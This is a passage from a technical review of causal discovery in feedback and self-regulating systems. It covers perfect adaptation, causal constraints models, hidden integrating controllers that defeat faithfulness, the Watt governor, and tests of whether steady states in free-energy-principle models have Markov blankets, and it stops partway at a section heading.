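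Blom and Mooij compared the adaptive model with measurements of human cells that Karen Sachs and colleagues published in 2005. Researchers often use these data to test causal discovery algorithms. A MEK inhibitor raised active RAF and MEK and lowered active ERK. Sachs and colleagues' model, RAF → MEK → ERK, predicts only the fall in ERK. It accounts for two of the five observations that Blom and Mooij checked, while the adaptive model accounts for four. Neither model explains why MEK and ERK were independent both with and without the inhibitor.

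This is good evidence for feedback, but weaker evidence for perfect adaptation. Ordinary feedback from ERK could also make RAF and MEK rise when a drug inhibits MEK. The more specific prediction is that RAF is independent of the inhibitor given MEK, but the data reject it (p ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁸). The dependence between MEK and the inhibitor given RAF is far stronger, though (p ≈ 10⁻¹⁶⁷), a difference that imperfect adaptation would produce. Blom and Mooij do not claim that their model is realistic, and they doubt that the data can settle how the pathway works.

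### Fixed points that structural causal models cannot represent

A structural causal model gives each variable an equation in terms of its causes, and an intervention replaces that equation with a constant. *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models* (Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf, 2013) shows how to derive such a model by setting each variable's rate of change to zero. The method suits systems that reach the same fixed point from every starting state. Similarly, Beretta shows that a structural causal model correctly predicts the long-run effects of interventions in stable linear time series with noise.

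Interventions can destroy that stability. If a pump holds the bathtub's outflow at 4 while the inflow is 5, the level keeps rising and the model has no fixed point.

In other systems, the fixed point depends on the starting state. Blom, Bongers and Mooij (2018), in *Beyond Structural Causal Models*, study a reaction in which an enzyme binds a substrate to form a complex, which then splits into a product and the free enzyme. Substrate flows in at a constant rate and product flows out. The total amount of enzyme, free and bound, never changes, so it depends on how the reaction began. With the rate constants from their simulation, the fixed points are:

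| Total enzyme | Substrate | Free enzyme | Complex | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 1.64 | 0.36 | 0.80 |

They prove that no structural causal model of these four concentrations can represent this behaviour under all interventions. If an experimenter holds any three concentrations fixed, the fourth settles at a value that depends only on those three. The four possible experiments of this kind determine the four structural equations, none of which contains the starting state. Both rows of the table satisfy these equations, so the model does not determine which fixed point a given reaction will reach.

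The proof depends on which interventions are possible. If nobody can set the concentration of the complex directly, a structural causal model works for the other three concentrations, with the total amount of enzyme as an outside input.

Blom, Bongers and Mooij propose causal constraints models as an alternative. Each equation comes with a list of the interventions under which it still holds. For example, free enzyme plus complex equals its starting total unless an experimenter sets either of them. If the experimenter holds the complex at 0.5, the constraints have no solution, which is correct because the reaction never settles.

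Causal constraints models can include relations that no intervention can break, which makes them useful for variables calculated from others. Body mass index, for example, is calculated from weight and height. In a structural causal model, an experimenter could set all three to incompatible values, but a causal constraints model has no solution in that case.

Causal constraints models lack a graph, and therefore d-separation and the graphical definition of a Markov blanket. Blom and colleagues later suggested applying causal ordering to whichever constraints hold under a given intervention. This recovers a graph of independences, but an analyst may need a different graph for each intervention. Blom, Bongers and Mooij prove that a causal constraints model exists for a very wide class of dynamical systems, but the general construction uses a separate constraint for every set of variables that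 someone might hold fixed, which means 16 constraints for four variables.

### Measuring the transient and choosing interventions

If the equations are available, an analyst can check whether each variable still appears in the fixed-point equation that came from its own rate of change. If every variable does, each one shares a cluster with its own equation, and reversals like the bathtub's do not occur. The check fails for the bathtub's water level, which is missing from the level equation, and for ERK, which is missing from the approximate ERK equation. Even without a reversal, an arrow in the Markov ordering graph may not represent a direct effect if the system contains loops.

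When the equations aren't available, the most direct check is to change one input, keep it at its new value, and record every variable until the system settles again. The first variable to change shows where the input acts. Immediately after someone narrows the drain, only the outflow is changing, at a rate of −1.67. The level starts to rise once outflow falls below inflow, and the pressure follows the level. If someone opens the tap further instead, the level changes first.

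The measurements must be frequent enough to record the response. The outflow reaches its lowest point after about 1.7 time units and stays within 1% of its final value after about 25, so an analyst who waited 30 units before measuring would see no effect. For slow systems, the transient may matter more than the fixed point. In Beretta's example, a government fixes the number of births per year. The population's age structure would take about 110 years to settle, and the effects on the workforce and pensions would come long before that.

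Interventions can reveal a reversal even when only settled data are available. Blom and Mooij prove that a system can adapt perfectly if changing the mechanism that drives a known variable has either of two effects. The first is that the variable settles back to its original distribution, as outflow does after someone changes the drain. The second is that another variable changes even though it is not downstream of the known variable in the graph learned from settled data, as when rain acts on the level but changes the outflow. Their proof assumes that the intervention alters every variable downstream of the changed equation in the causal ordering graph, so a weak intervention or a small sample could give a false positive.

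Holding a variable fixed is a stronger test, because it breaks any feedback loop through that variable. If a hose holds the level at 6, outflow depends on drain size even after the tub has settled. To test a proposed boundary, an analyst can hold its variables fixed, change something outside, and see whether the inside responds. The analyst should report how they held each variable fixed, because the hose and the change in gravity both set the level to 6 but affected everything else differently.

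## Recognising systems that regulate themselves

Many people take regulation as a mark of agency, because a thermostat or a warm-blooded animal acts to keep something near a particular value. But a good regulator removes the effects of its surroundings on the variable it regulates, and a statistical test needs those effects to find the regulator. Dependence can therefore disappear while the system is still changing, unlike in the bathtub, where it disappeared once the water had settled.

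### An integrating controller

Kennaway's simplest example has four variables. The perception P is the quantity that the controller senses, and the reference R is the value that P should have. The output O is the controller's action, and the disturbance D is everything else that affects P:

rate of change of O = k(R − P)

P = O + D

The gain k determines how fast the controller corrects errors. Suppose R is 0, k is 100 per second, and D jumps from 0 to 1. P also jumps to 1, so O starts to fall at 100 per second. P drops to 0.37 after 0.01 seconds and to 0.007 after 0.05 seconds. O settles at −1, which exactly offsets D, although the controller never senses D.

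Kennaway then simulated 1,000 seconds in which D varied smoothly and randomly on a timescale of about one second:

| Pair | Direct causal link | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| O and P | Yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
| P and D | Yes, from D to P | 0.043 |
| O and D | No | −0.999 |

The correlations are near zero where causation is direct and near one in magnitude where it is indirect. All three follow from the equations. With R at 0, P is proportional to the rate of change of O, so the two are uncorrelated for the same reason as the capacitor's voltage and current. Because P and O are uncorrelated and D = P − O, the variance of D is the sum of their variances. If r is the standard deviation of P divided by that of D, the correlation between P and D is r, and the correlation between O and D is −√(1 − r²). In the simulation, the standard deviation of D was 23.2 times that of P, so r was 0.043.

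| r | P and D | O and D | O and P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (poor control) | 0.9 | −0.44 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 0.043 | 0.043 | −0.999 | 0 |
| 0.0043 | 0.0043 | −0.99999 | 0 |

Better control therefore makes the disturbance harder to detect in the very variable through which it reaches the controller.

### More data, other settings and noise

The simulation produced a million readings, but successive readings were nearly identical. Kennaway found that correlations between unrelated signals of this kind had a standard deviation of 0.023, the same as would be expected from about 1,900 independent samples. He therefore treats any correlation below about 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero. Sampling more often does not help, because the extra readings add almost no new information.

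A longer run helps a little. The correlation of 0.043 between P and D is real, and it would reach two standard errors in a run of about 1,150 seconds. But if the gain were ten times higher, the correlation would be about a tenth as large, and reaching two standard errors would take about 32 hours.

Even unlimited data would lead to the wrong graph. Among readings taken at the same moment, the only independence is between O and P, and they become dependent given D. The PC algorithm would therefore return the collider O → D ← P. According to this graph, the controller's output and perception both cause the disturbance and do not affect each other, which is wrong on every point.

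O and P are independent at every gain. If the disturbance changes too fast for the controller to keep up with, P follows D and the correlation between O and D also approaches zero, so the output has almost no correlation with either P or D.

The exact relation P = O + D may not reveal the controller if even a small part of D is unmeasured. Kennaway tests this by dividing D into a measured part and an unmeasured part that contributes a tenth of its variance. The correlation between P and the sum of O and the measured disturbance falls from 1 to 0.132, because the unmeasured part, though small compared with D, varies about seven times as much as P. Better control makes P vary less, so even less unmeasured disturbance is enough to hide the relation.

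### The Watt governor

Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, analyses an older regulator, the Watt governor. In this device, a steam engine turns a spindle with two weighted arms attached. If the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close a valve, which reduces the steam supply and slows the engine. If the engine slows down, the arms drop and open the valve.

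Suppose the engine takes 100 time steps to recover from a disturbance. A brief increase in its load at step 0 affects its speed at step 1, which affects the arms, the steam and the speed at later steps. A causal path therefore leads from the load at step 0 to the speed at step 100. But if the governor works, the two are uncorrelated, so faithfulness fails.

Weinberger argues that this failure does not come from cancelling paths, so the measure-zero defence does not apply. A regulator does not need two effects to match exactly, as the cancelling example does. If Kennaway's controller updates every 0.001 seconds, a gain of 100 removes 10% of the remaining error at each step, so 0.003% of the original error is left after 100 steps. A gain of 50 leaves 0.6%, and any gain between 0 and 2,000 makes the error shrink.

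The error in this linear model never reaches exactly zero, so one could argue that faithfulness still holds. But after one second less than one part in 10⁴⁵ of the error remains, and no one could detect so small a dependence in any dataset.

Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026) do describe regulation as cancellation in *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery*. In their example, one gene affects another both directly and through a third gene that compensates. They write that cancellations are "very likely" in practice because evolution and engineers produce control systems. On this description, the strengths of the paths must match, but Andersen's point about tuned systems applies, so the measure-zero defence fails whether or not regulation is described as cancellation.

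### Weinberger's reply

Weinberger nevertheless thinks these failures do little harm to causal inference. He distinguishes a dynamic model, which describes the engine while it is recovering, from an equilibrium model, which describes it after it has settled. The failure appears only when someone extends the dynamic model beyond its own timescale, over enough steps for the engine to settle.

He also argues that the missing dependence reflects a real absence of causation at the longer timescale. Turning on an oven in a room with a thermostat warms the room briefly but does not affect its long-run temperature. With cancelling paths, by contrast, the causal relations still exist but are hard to discover.

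Weinberger's strongest claim is that causal inference is possible only because of such failures. Bertrand Russell argued in 1912 that causal concepts have no place in fundamental physics, and later sceptics have added that each event at that level depends on a vast number of others. If all these small influences persisted, nobody could explain a large-scale event by a few causes. Feedback makes many of them die out, which leaves the independences that large-scale causal models need. Weinberger does not claim to have refuted the sceptics. The governor's equations already separate fast changes from slow ones, and a truly interconnected system might not allow this.

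*Homeostasis and Causal Control* (Weinberger, 2025) develops the analysis and explains that the governor matches the steam supply to the load. At equilibrium, this relation is strong and easy to observe. The paper also corrects a common description of the governor as keeping the engine's speed constant under different lasting loads. A heavier load needs more steam, which requires a lower arm angle, and the arms drop only if the engine runs more slowly. From the equation for the arms, lowering their angle from 50° to 45° requires the speed to fall by about 5%.

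The reply is convincing for someone who knows the equations and wants to predict how the engine will behave, but it is less useful for finding an unknown regulator. Weinberger starts from the dynamic model, and acknowledges that equilibrium data alone do not show which interventions would make the equilibrium model fail. The governor's equilibrium graph runs from load to steam to arm angle to speed, so speed, the variable the governor senses, comes last. Someone looking for an agent wants to know which part senses and which part acts, but the equilibrium model leaves out the short-term dynamics that contain this information.

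### Which violations can be detected

An analyst can sometimes tell from the data that faithfulness has failed without knowing the true graph. In *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference*, Zhang and Spirtes call a violation detectable if no directed acyclic graph has exactly the same independences as the distribution. The violation is undetectable if some false graph has them, as in the cancelling example.

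They prove that every undetectable violation involves a triangle, a set of three variables that are all directly connected. The proof assumes that the true graph satisfies the causal Markov condition and that removing any arrow would violate it. In the example of birth control pills and thrombosis, suppose that pregnancy causes thrombosis by slowing the blood, and that researchers also measure blood flow. The graph then has no triangle, so an exact cancellation becomes detectable.

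Zhang and Spirtes count thermostats among the detectable cases. Whether the furnace is on now affects the temperature soon afterwards, but not the temperature much later. The failure occurs along a chain of effects, without a triangle.

A similar problem arises in finite data when the dependence is weak but not zero. Suppose the furnace's output at noon has a correlation of 0.2 with the temperature at one o'clock, which has a correlation of 0.2 with the temperature at two o'clock. If the variables are Gaussian and form a chain, the correlation between the furnace's output and the two o'clock temperature is 0.04. With 400 samples, the standard error is about 0.05, so a test would usually find both links but miss the overall dependence. PC would then treat the one o'clock temperature as a collider and draw an arrow from the two o'clock temperature back to it.

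Zhang and Spirtes' modified algorithm, Conservative PC, also tests whether the first and last variables are independent given the middle one. Here it would usually find that they are again independent, which fits neither a collider nor a chain, so it does not decide the directions. In simulations by Joseph Ramsey, Conservative PC was also more accurate than PC on moderate samples when faithfulness held.

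Kennaway objects that such checks cannot detect his controllers, because their data are faithful to a graph other than the true one. O → D ← P is such a graph, which supports his objection. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem covers only acyclic graphs, and O and P affect each other in a loop. The thermostat example avoids the loop by treating the temperature at each time as a separate variable. Weinberger points out that the example's graph also has no arrow from the temperature to the thermostat, so it leaves out the sensing that makes a thermostat work.

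*Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) describes several search methods that allow loops, including one that Thomas Richardson published in 1996, but notes that conditional independences cannot distinguish some feedback structures. Richardson's method also assumes faithfulness, which Kennaway's controller violates.

Measurements over time are more promising than Kennaway allows. Over a short interval, the change in O is about −100 times P times the length of the interval, so P and the change in O have a correlation close to −1. But the measurements of P must be accurate, because P varies so little that an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1 would reduce the correlation to about −0.4. P also predicts changes in D almost as well, since O and D nearly mirror each other. To see that D changes first, an analyst would need to resolve the delay of about 0.01 seconds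 before O responds.

### Signs of a regulator

Someone looking for an agent can use the pattern that misleads the standard tests. The signs are a variable that stays steadier than its known influences would suggest and another variable whose changes offset those influences. In the simulation, D alone would have given P a standard deviation of 1, but the actual value was 0.043, and O was almost exactly −D.

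The first sign requires knowing roughly how much the variable would change without regulation. It is also weak by itself, because a heavy object or a thick wall can keep something steady without being a controller. Kennaway compares his controller with a ball in a bowl. When a slowly changing force pushes the ball, the ball's position and the restoring force both remain proportional to the push, so all three stay strongly correlated.

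Some controllers behave the same way. Suppose O is −22.2 times P. Once the system settles, P is D/23.2, which is as steady as in Kennaway's example, but every pair of variables has a correlation of 1 or −1. Kennaway's controller is therefore hidden because it integrates errors over time, not because it keeps P steady. Good control still makes a proportional controller harder to detect when measurements are noisy. If the measurement error in P is again 0.1 and D has a standard deviation of 1, the observed correlation between P and D is about 0.4, and ten times better control reduces it to 0.04.

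The second sign can be weak too. In another of Kennaway's examples, two disturbances act at different points in the loop. The controller counteracts both, but its output has a correlation of −0.53 with one and about −0.03 with the other. An output can also mirror a disturbance without any feedback, because the system senses the disturbance directly.

A regulated variable can change if the agent's goal changes. When Kennaway let the goal R vary as much as the disturbance D, the regulated variable P followed R with a correlation of 0.998. The output had correlations of about 0.72 with P and R and −0.72 with D, but −0.002 with the error R − P, the only variable it directly depends on. If R is hidden inside the agent, an observer sees P change for no visible reason and barely respond to its surroundings.

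A system that clearly regulates itself may not contain a representation of its goal. Weinberger argues that an integrating controller has an internal target because it must keep track of past deviations from that target. The governor has no such target, and an engineer's desired speed is only a way of describing the governor.

The strong correlation between output and disturbance can also make influences seem to cross a system's boundary without passing through its sensor. In Kennaway's example, a candle near a thermostat makes the furnace produce less heat, which cools the rest of the room. The thermostat senses only its own temperature, but an observer might search for a mechanism by which the furnace detects candles.

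In the simulation with an unmeasured disturbance, the output and the measured disturbance have about 1.1 nats of mutual information, and conditioning on the current value of P does not reduce it. Every influence on the controller passes through P, but the output depends on P's past values as well as its current one. An analyst who treated P as the boundary would wrongly conclude that the environment reaches the controller by some other route.

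## Testing whether a steady state has a Markov blanket

In Kennaway's controller, every outside influence on the output passes through the perception, but the output still depends statistically on the disturbance given the perception's current value. This mismatch between causal structure and conditional independence also arises in systems without a controller. It is a particular problem for the free energy principle, which uses the statistics of a steady state to define boundaries.

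Friston (2013) argues in *Life as we know it* that if systems affect one another only through short-range forces, remote systems must be conditionally independent, and a Markov blanket therefore separates a system's inside from its outside. Later work replaces short-range forces with sparse coupling, where some variables have no direct effect on others. It divides the variables into internal, external, sensory and active ones, and proposes the sensory and active variables as the blanket. Internal and external variables do not directly affect each other, external variables do not directly affect active ones, and internal variables do not directly affect sensory ones. In vision, for example, the internal variables could describe the visual cortex, the external ones an object's position, the sensory ones the retina and the active ones the eye muscles.

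Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle*, explain how the theory interprets a system with a steady state and a Markov blanket. Each blanket state has a most likely internal state and a most likely external state. If a function maps the first to the second, we can read the internal state as encoding a guess about the outside. Variational free energy is the improbability of the blanket's state, −ln P(blanket), plus a penalty for the difference between the guess and the true distribution of external states. According to the theory, internal states change on average in the direction that lowers this quantity. Statisticians minimise the same quantity to approximate Bayesian inference, so the system appears to infer what lies outside it.

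### A blanket in a model and a boundary in the world

Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, summarises a 2022 objection by Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues that the literature on the free energy principle confuses two kinds of blanket. Judea Pearl's original Markov blanket is a set of conditional independences in a joint distribution, so it belongs to a model. Friston's blanket also limits which influences can pass between an inside and an outside, so saying that a system has one is a claim about the world. In the earlier example, the room's temperature screens off the occupant from the weather, which makes it a blanket in the model but not the occupant's physical boundary.

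*A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2021) proves that neither sparse coupling nor conditional independence implies the other. Its examples are linear systems with one external, one sensory, one active and one internal variable, all subject to equal independent noise. In one system, every coupling that the sparse pattern allows has a strength of −2/3, yet the internal and external variables have a partial correlation of 0.15 given the other two, which is a conditional mutual information of 0.012 nats. Such dependence is typical, because if one of the model's two coupling strengths is held constant, the dependence disappears only at a few exact values of the other.

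In another system, most couplings have a strength of −1/2, but the internal and external variables also affect each other directly. When this direct coupling has one exact strength, about −0.08, the internal and external variables are independent given the sensory and active variables. A blanket can therefore exist without a boundary, although this requires the same kind of coincidence as cancelling paths.

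Biehl and colleagues also criticise the step from having a Markov blanket to performing inference. In the theory's original form, the internal state encodes a distribution over external states, and this distribution equals the true one given the blanket. They construct systems with both sparse coupling and a Markov blanket in which no suitable encoded distribution exists. In another system, suitable distributions exist but can differ from the true one by any amount. Newer versions of the theory avoid these counterexamples by using the most likely internal state for each blanket state instead of the actual internal state. But the most likely internal state is a function of the blanket, so it is unclear why the beliefs should belong to the interior rather than the blanket.

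Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, reply that the theory covers only blankets that emerge from sparse coupling, and that the counterexamples do not violate its assumptions. They add the restriction that there must be no circulation between the internal and active variables on one side and the external and sensory variables on the other. Circulation is the part of a system's motion that moves it among states without changing their long-run probabilities, like the clockwise drift of the particle on a ring in the background section.

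Such restrictions can rule out too many interactions between variables. Biehl and colleagues examine a stricter restriction from an earlier paper, which also forbids circulation between the blanket and the variables on either side of it. They prove that under this restriction sensory variables cannot directly affect internal ones and active variables cannot directly affect external ones, so it is hard to see what would make these variables sensory or active.

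### A linear example with three variables

A smaller system shows why sparse coupling fails to produce a blanket. Let b be a noisy variable that drives both x and y:

rate of change of b = −b + noise

rate of change of x = kb − x + noise

rate of change of y = kb − y + noise

The three noise terms are independent, each with variance 2 per unit time. Neither x nor y directly affects the other, so b is the only possible boundary between them.

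In the steady state, variances and covariances no longer change. Setting their rates of change to zero gives:

- −2 Var(b) + 2 = 0, so Var(b) = 1
- −2 Cov(b, x) + k Var(b) = 0, so Cov(b, x) = k/2, and likewise for y
- −2 Var(x) + 2k Cov(b, x) + 2 = 0, so Var(x) = 1 + k²/2, and likewise for y
- −2 Cov(x, y) + 2k Cov(b, x) = 0, so Cov(x, y) = k²/2

Conditioning on the current value of b subtracts Cov(b, x)²/Var(b) = k²/4 from the variance of x, from the variance of y and from their covariance. This leaves variances of 1 + k²/4 and a covariance of k²/4, so the partial correlation is:

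(k²/4) / (1 + k²/4) = k² / (4 + k²)

For k = 2, x and y have a correlation of 0.667 (0.294 nats of mutual information). Conditioning on b lowers the correlation only to 0.5 (0.144 nats), so about half of the mutual information remains even though x and y influence each other only through b.

The dependence remains because earlier values of b still affect both x and y, and the current value of b gives only rough information about those earlier values. Conditioning on the whole history of b would remove the dependence.

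A slower blanket reveals more about its own past. Suppose b decays at a rate r instead of 1, and its noise changes so that its variance stays at 1. The partial correlation becomes k²r / ((1 + r)² + k²r). With k = 2:

| Decay rate of b | Correlation of x and y | Correlation given b |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.04 |

When a blanket changes a hundred times more slowly than the variables it separates, those variables are almost independent given the blanket. This supports a condition Friston attached to the original claim, that a blanket should change slowly compared with the states it couples. Sparse coupling alone does not guarantee that this condition holds.

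#### Symmetric coupling

Now let x and y also affect b, with the same strength k:

rate of change of b = kx + ky − b + noise

This system settles into a steady state only if k is below 0.707. At k = 0.5, x and y have a correlation of 0.333, compared with 0.111 in the one-way system with the same k. But given b, the correlation is 0.059 in the one-way system and exactly zero in the symmetric system, so adding the two arrows makes b screen off x from y completely.

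The explanation is detailed balance. If the coupling is symmetric and the noise is equal, every transition is as frequent as its reverse, and the probability of a state is proportional to exp(−E), where E is its energy:

E = ½(b² + x² + y²) − kbx − kby

Once b is fixed, each remaining term contains x or y but not both, so the probability splits into a factor for x and a factor for y. This means x and y are conditionally independent given b. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues, 2022) gives this argument for any system with detailed balance whose energy divides into an internal part and an external part that share only the blanket.

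Sparse coupling guarantees a Markov blanket if the system has detailed balance, but a blanket can also exist without it. For example, if four variables form a ring and each drives the next with equal strength, the system circulates and so lacks detailed balance, but any two opposite variables are still exactly independent given the other two. Organisms also lack detailed balance, because they consume energy to stay alive, so the guarantee does not cover the systems that the theory is mainly meant to describe.

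### Tests on small systems

In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) studied linear systems with weak coupling. They used the inverse of the covariance matrix, which in a Gaussian steady state has a zero for each pair of variables that are independent given all the others. To a first approximation, sparse coupling makes the entries between internal and external variables zero. In the next approximation, each blanket variable that affects both an internal and an external variable adds −¼ times the product of its two effects to the entry for that pair. In the three-variable example, this is −k²/4.

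These contributions vanish only if they cancel or if no blanket variable affects both the interior and the environment. The second condition holds in a loop where the environment affects the sensors, the sensors affect the interior, the interior affects the actuators, and the actuators affect the environment. Aguilera and colleagues find that even these loops generally lose their blankets when coupling is stronger.

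When coupling is weak, conditional independence fails only slightly. At k = 0.2, the partial correlation in the three-variable example is 0.0099, so detecting it at two standard errors would take about 41,000 independent samples. An analyst with less data would probably accept b as a blanket. This error hardly matters for prediction, but a small partial correlation does not support the claim that sparse coupling produces exact blankets.

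The same paper finds a problem later in the argument, which is that the function from most likely internal states to most likely external states does not depend on having a blanket. In the one-way example with k = 2, the most likely values of x and y both equal b, even though x and y are not independent given b. Average motion also does not show how the most likely state changes. When b = 1, x rises at an average rate of 2 × 1 − 1 = 1, but b is decaying, so the most likely value of x falls at an average rate of 1. With symmetric coupling the blanket is exact, but the average motion of x given b is zero even though the most likely x keeps changing with b.

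Proponents answer that the theory describes behaviour only on average. Aguilera and colleagues object that an average leaves out the system's history, which is needed to predict its behaviour.

#### Two Lorenz systems

Linear systems are unusually simple. According to the 2022 paper, Friston responded to the critique by saying that they describe living things poorly, so the paper tests two nonlinear models.

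The first joins two copies of the three-variable Lorenz system. The copies affect each other only through one variable in each, and these two variables form the blanket. The other two variables of one copy form the interior, and those of the other copy form the exterior. Friston, Heins and colleagues had found a blanket in this model in *Stochastic Chaos and Markov Blankets* (2021) after approximating its steady state by a Gaussian distribution. They did not claim that the true steady state has one.

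Aguilera, Poc-López, Heins and colleagues ran ten million trajectories from random starting points and estimated the conditional mutual information between interior and exterior directly. It was clearly above zero when the copies were coupled and near zero when they were not. The Gaussian approximation had missed this dependence, much as correlation misses the dependence between successive values of a logistic map.

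The test divided the range of each variable into 25 intervals. This makes 244 million cells, or about 24 for every trajectory, and such sparse data can create false dependence. The uncoupled copies are a good check for this problem, but they cannot show whether measuring the blanket coarsely weakened its screening, because they have no dependence to screen off. The test is therefore good evidence against a blanket, but the estimated size of the dependence is less certain.

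#### Six spins

The second model is small enough that its steady state can be calculated exactly rather than estimated. It is an Ising model, in which each variable, called a spin, is either +1 or −1 and tends to align with or against the spins that affect it. The model has six spins, which update one at a time, and the interior and exterior are not directly coupled.

They generated 10,000 sets of random couplings for each setting and used entropy production to measure how far each system was from detailed balance. The higher the entropy production, the more easily an observer could tell a recording of the system from the same recording played backwards. For the particle that moves clockwise around a ring with probability 0.6 and anticlockwise with probability 0.4, it is 0.2 × ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.081 nats per step, and it would be zero if the two probabilities were equal.

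When all the couplings were equal, entropy production and conditional mutual information were both zero, as the energy argument predicts. When the couplings were asymmetric, both were positive and tended to rise together. The conditional dependence was especially strong near the transition between ordered and disordered behaviour. This correlation was found within one family of models, and the ring with equal couplings is far from detailed balance but still has a blanket. Because the calculation was exact, though, sampling error cannot explain the missing blankets.

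### Larger systems and weak blankets

Both nonlinear models have only six variables. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) replies that blankets are rare in small systems but ubiquitous in large ones. This reply is based on the sparse coupling conjecture that sufficiently large, sparsely coupled random systems have Markov blankets.

Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, derive the exact condition for linear systems. Suppose variable v does not directly affect variable u. Then u and v are independent given all the other variables if and only if a sum of products over third variables w is zero. Each product is the circulation between u and w times the entry for w and v in the inverse covariance matrix. In the one-way example with k = 2, the circulation between x and b is 1 and the entry for b and y is −1/3. Their product is −1/3, which equals the entry for x and y, so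 the screening fails. With detailed balance there is no circulation, so every product is zero.

Heins and Da Costa agree with Aguilera and colleagues that sparse coupling does not generally imply a blanket. They argue that it probably does in large systems with local interactions, because most of the factors in the products are then zero. This is plausible for cells in a tissue or animals in a group. But they also assume that most entries in the inverse covariance matrix are zero, and each of those zeros is already a conditional independence, so they assume part of what they set out to show. They say that future work should check whether realistic models meet such conditions.

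Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Weak Markov Blankets in High-Dimensional, Sparsely-Coupled Random Dynamical Systems*, relaxes the conjecture instead. A weak Markov blanket need not screen every variable at every timescale, only the ones that an observer wants to measure. This suits organisms, which constantly exchange matter with their surroundings. Sakthivadivel measures the failure of screening by Heins and Da Costa's sum, as a share of the largest value it could have. For n variables, the probability that this share exceeds ε for a given pair is less than:

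2 exp(−½(n − 1)ε²)

With ε = 0.1, the limit is about 1.3% for 1,001 variables and about 0.009% for 2,001. The proof assumes that the products average zero, are independent of one another and never exceed a fixed size. Sakthivadivel calls the systems that meet these conditions a particular class of complex systems, and reports that Friston has also suggested limiting the conjecture to sufficiently complex systems.

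The interior and exterior can be strongly dependent given b even when the share is small. Suppose b drives 100 internal variables and 100 external ones, each by the same equation as x and y, with k = 2. The entry in the inverse covariance matrix for each internal–external pair shrinks from −1/3 to −1/201, and Sakthivadivel's measure is at most 0.5%. But given b, the averages of the internal and external variables have a correlation of 0.99, and the mutual information between interior and exterior is 1.96 nats, compared with 0.144 nats in the original example. Every variable contains the same contribution from b's past plus its own noise, and averaging 100 of them removes most of the noise.

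This does not refute the theorem. Sakthivadivel acknowledges that the result concerns relative screening and that systems with long-range correlations can have extremely weak blankets. A single variable that drives 200 others creates such correlations. Even so, an analyst should measure the dependence between the whole interior and the whole exterior instead of inferring it from pairs.

In their later reply to critics, *From the free energy principle to a confederation of Bayesian mechanics*, Aguilera and colleagues describe the theory they had examined as one of several. Whether large systems have blankets still needed to be tested on a large system.

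### Self-replicating spots

Pearson ran such a test in October 2026, on a chemical model with about two million variables. In the Gray–Scott model, a chemical V makes more of itself by consuming another chemical, U. Both spread by diffusion across a surface, and their concentrations u and v follow these equations:

rate of change of u = diffusion − uv² + 0.018(1 − u)

rate of change of v = diffusion + uv² − 0.073v

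With these values, V gathers into spots that grow, divide, compete for U and disappear. The spots are compact, persist by exchanging material with their surroundings and interact only by diffusion, the shortest-range coupling possible. If any simple system has Markov blankets for the reasons Friston gave, this one should.

Pearson simulated the model on a grid of 1,024 × 1,024 points and used software to outline each spot. The interior variable was the average of v in the spot's core, and the exterior variable was the average of v in a surrounding ring 24 points wide, slightly more than a typical spot's radius of 21 points. The proposed blanket was the flux, the net amounts of U and V diffusing across the outline. The main dataset had 96,315 observations of spots from 500 snapshots of one long run. The model is deterministic, so the probabilities are frequencies across spots and times.

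| Conditioning on | Dependence between interior and exterior |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.075 nats |
| Flux of U and V across the boundary | 0.130 nats |
| Concentrations of U and V at the boundary | 0.061 nats |

Conditioning on the flux increased the dependence between interior and exterior by 73%. Pearson attributes this to the flux being a collider. Diffusion across a boundary depends on the difference between the concentrations on either side, so interior and exterior both affect the flux. If the flux is known, a higher concentration inside implies a higher concentration outside. The concentration at the boundary is a better candidate for a blanket, but conditioning on it removed only about a fifth of the dependence.

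A linear test alone would have been misleading. The correlation between interior and exterior was −0.240 and weakened to −0.190 given the main component of the flux, a 38% drop in shared variance. Some of this apparent screening may be a collider effect, because conditioning on a difference tends to add a positive correlation, which would partly offset the negative one. The linear test also misses much of the dependence, since two Gaussian variables with a correlation of −0.240 would have only 0.030 nats of mutual information.

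#### Checks and limits

The increase appeared in all 20 random subsamples of 8,000 observations, so it is not a sampling accident. The conditional dependence was at least 21 standard deviations above what Pearson obtained by shuffling exterior values among spots with similar flux. In a separate set of 1,000 runs, the dependence given the flux was 0.147 nats. Crowding, the spots' life stage, lasting differences between spots and fluctuations across the whole surface did not explain the result in linear tests.

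Outlining the spots by a fixed concentration threshold instead gave a similar increase in dependence, from 0.086 to 0.148 nats. Conditioning on the flux reduced the dependence only for pairs of touching spots that the software had to separate, from 0.039 to 0.017 nats.

Pearson also tested two other properties that Friston associates with blankets. The spots moved slowly, by about 3% of their radius in the time the background chemistry takes to relax. But the flux was not slow compared with the states it separates. Its correlation with its own past faded over about 60 time units, compared with 48 for the interior and 62 for the exterior. In the linear example, screening by the current value works worst when the speeds are similar. U always flowed in and V always flowed out. Pearson gives this little weight as evidence of separate sensory and active channels, because the software defines a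 spot as a region with much V and little U.

Averaging the interior and exterior can reduce the measured dependence between them but not increase it, so their true dependence given the flux is at least as large as the measured value. Pearson notes that this guarantee does not extend to averaging the blanket. Two average concentrations are a coarse summary of a whole outline, so the test rules out these summaries as blankets, but not every possible description of the boundary.

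Pearson's test also uses single moments instead of histories and covers one model with one set of parameters. That model has no random fluctuations, whereas Friston's theory assumes them.

#### A thick band

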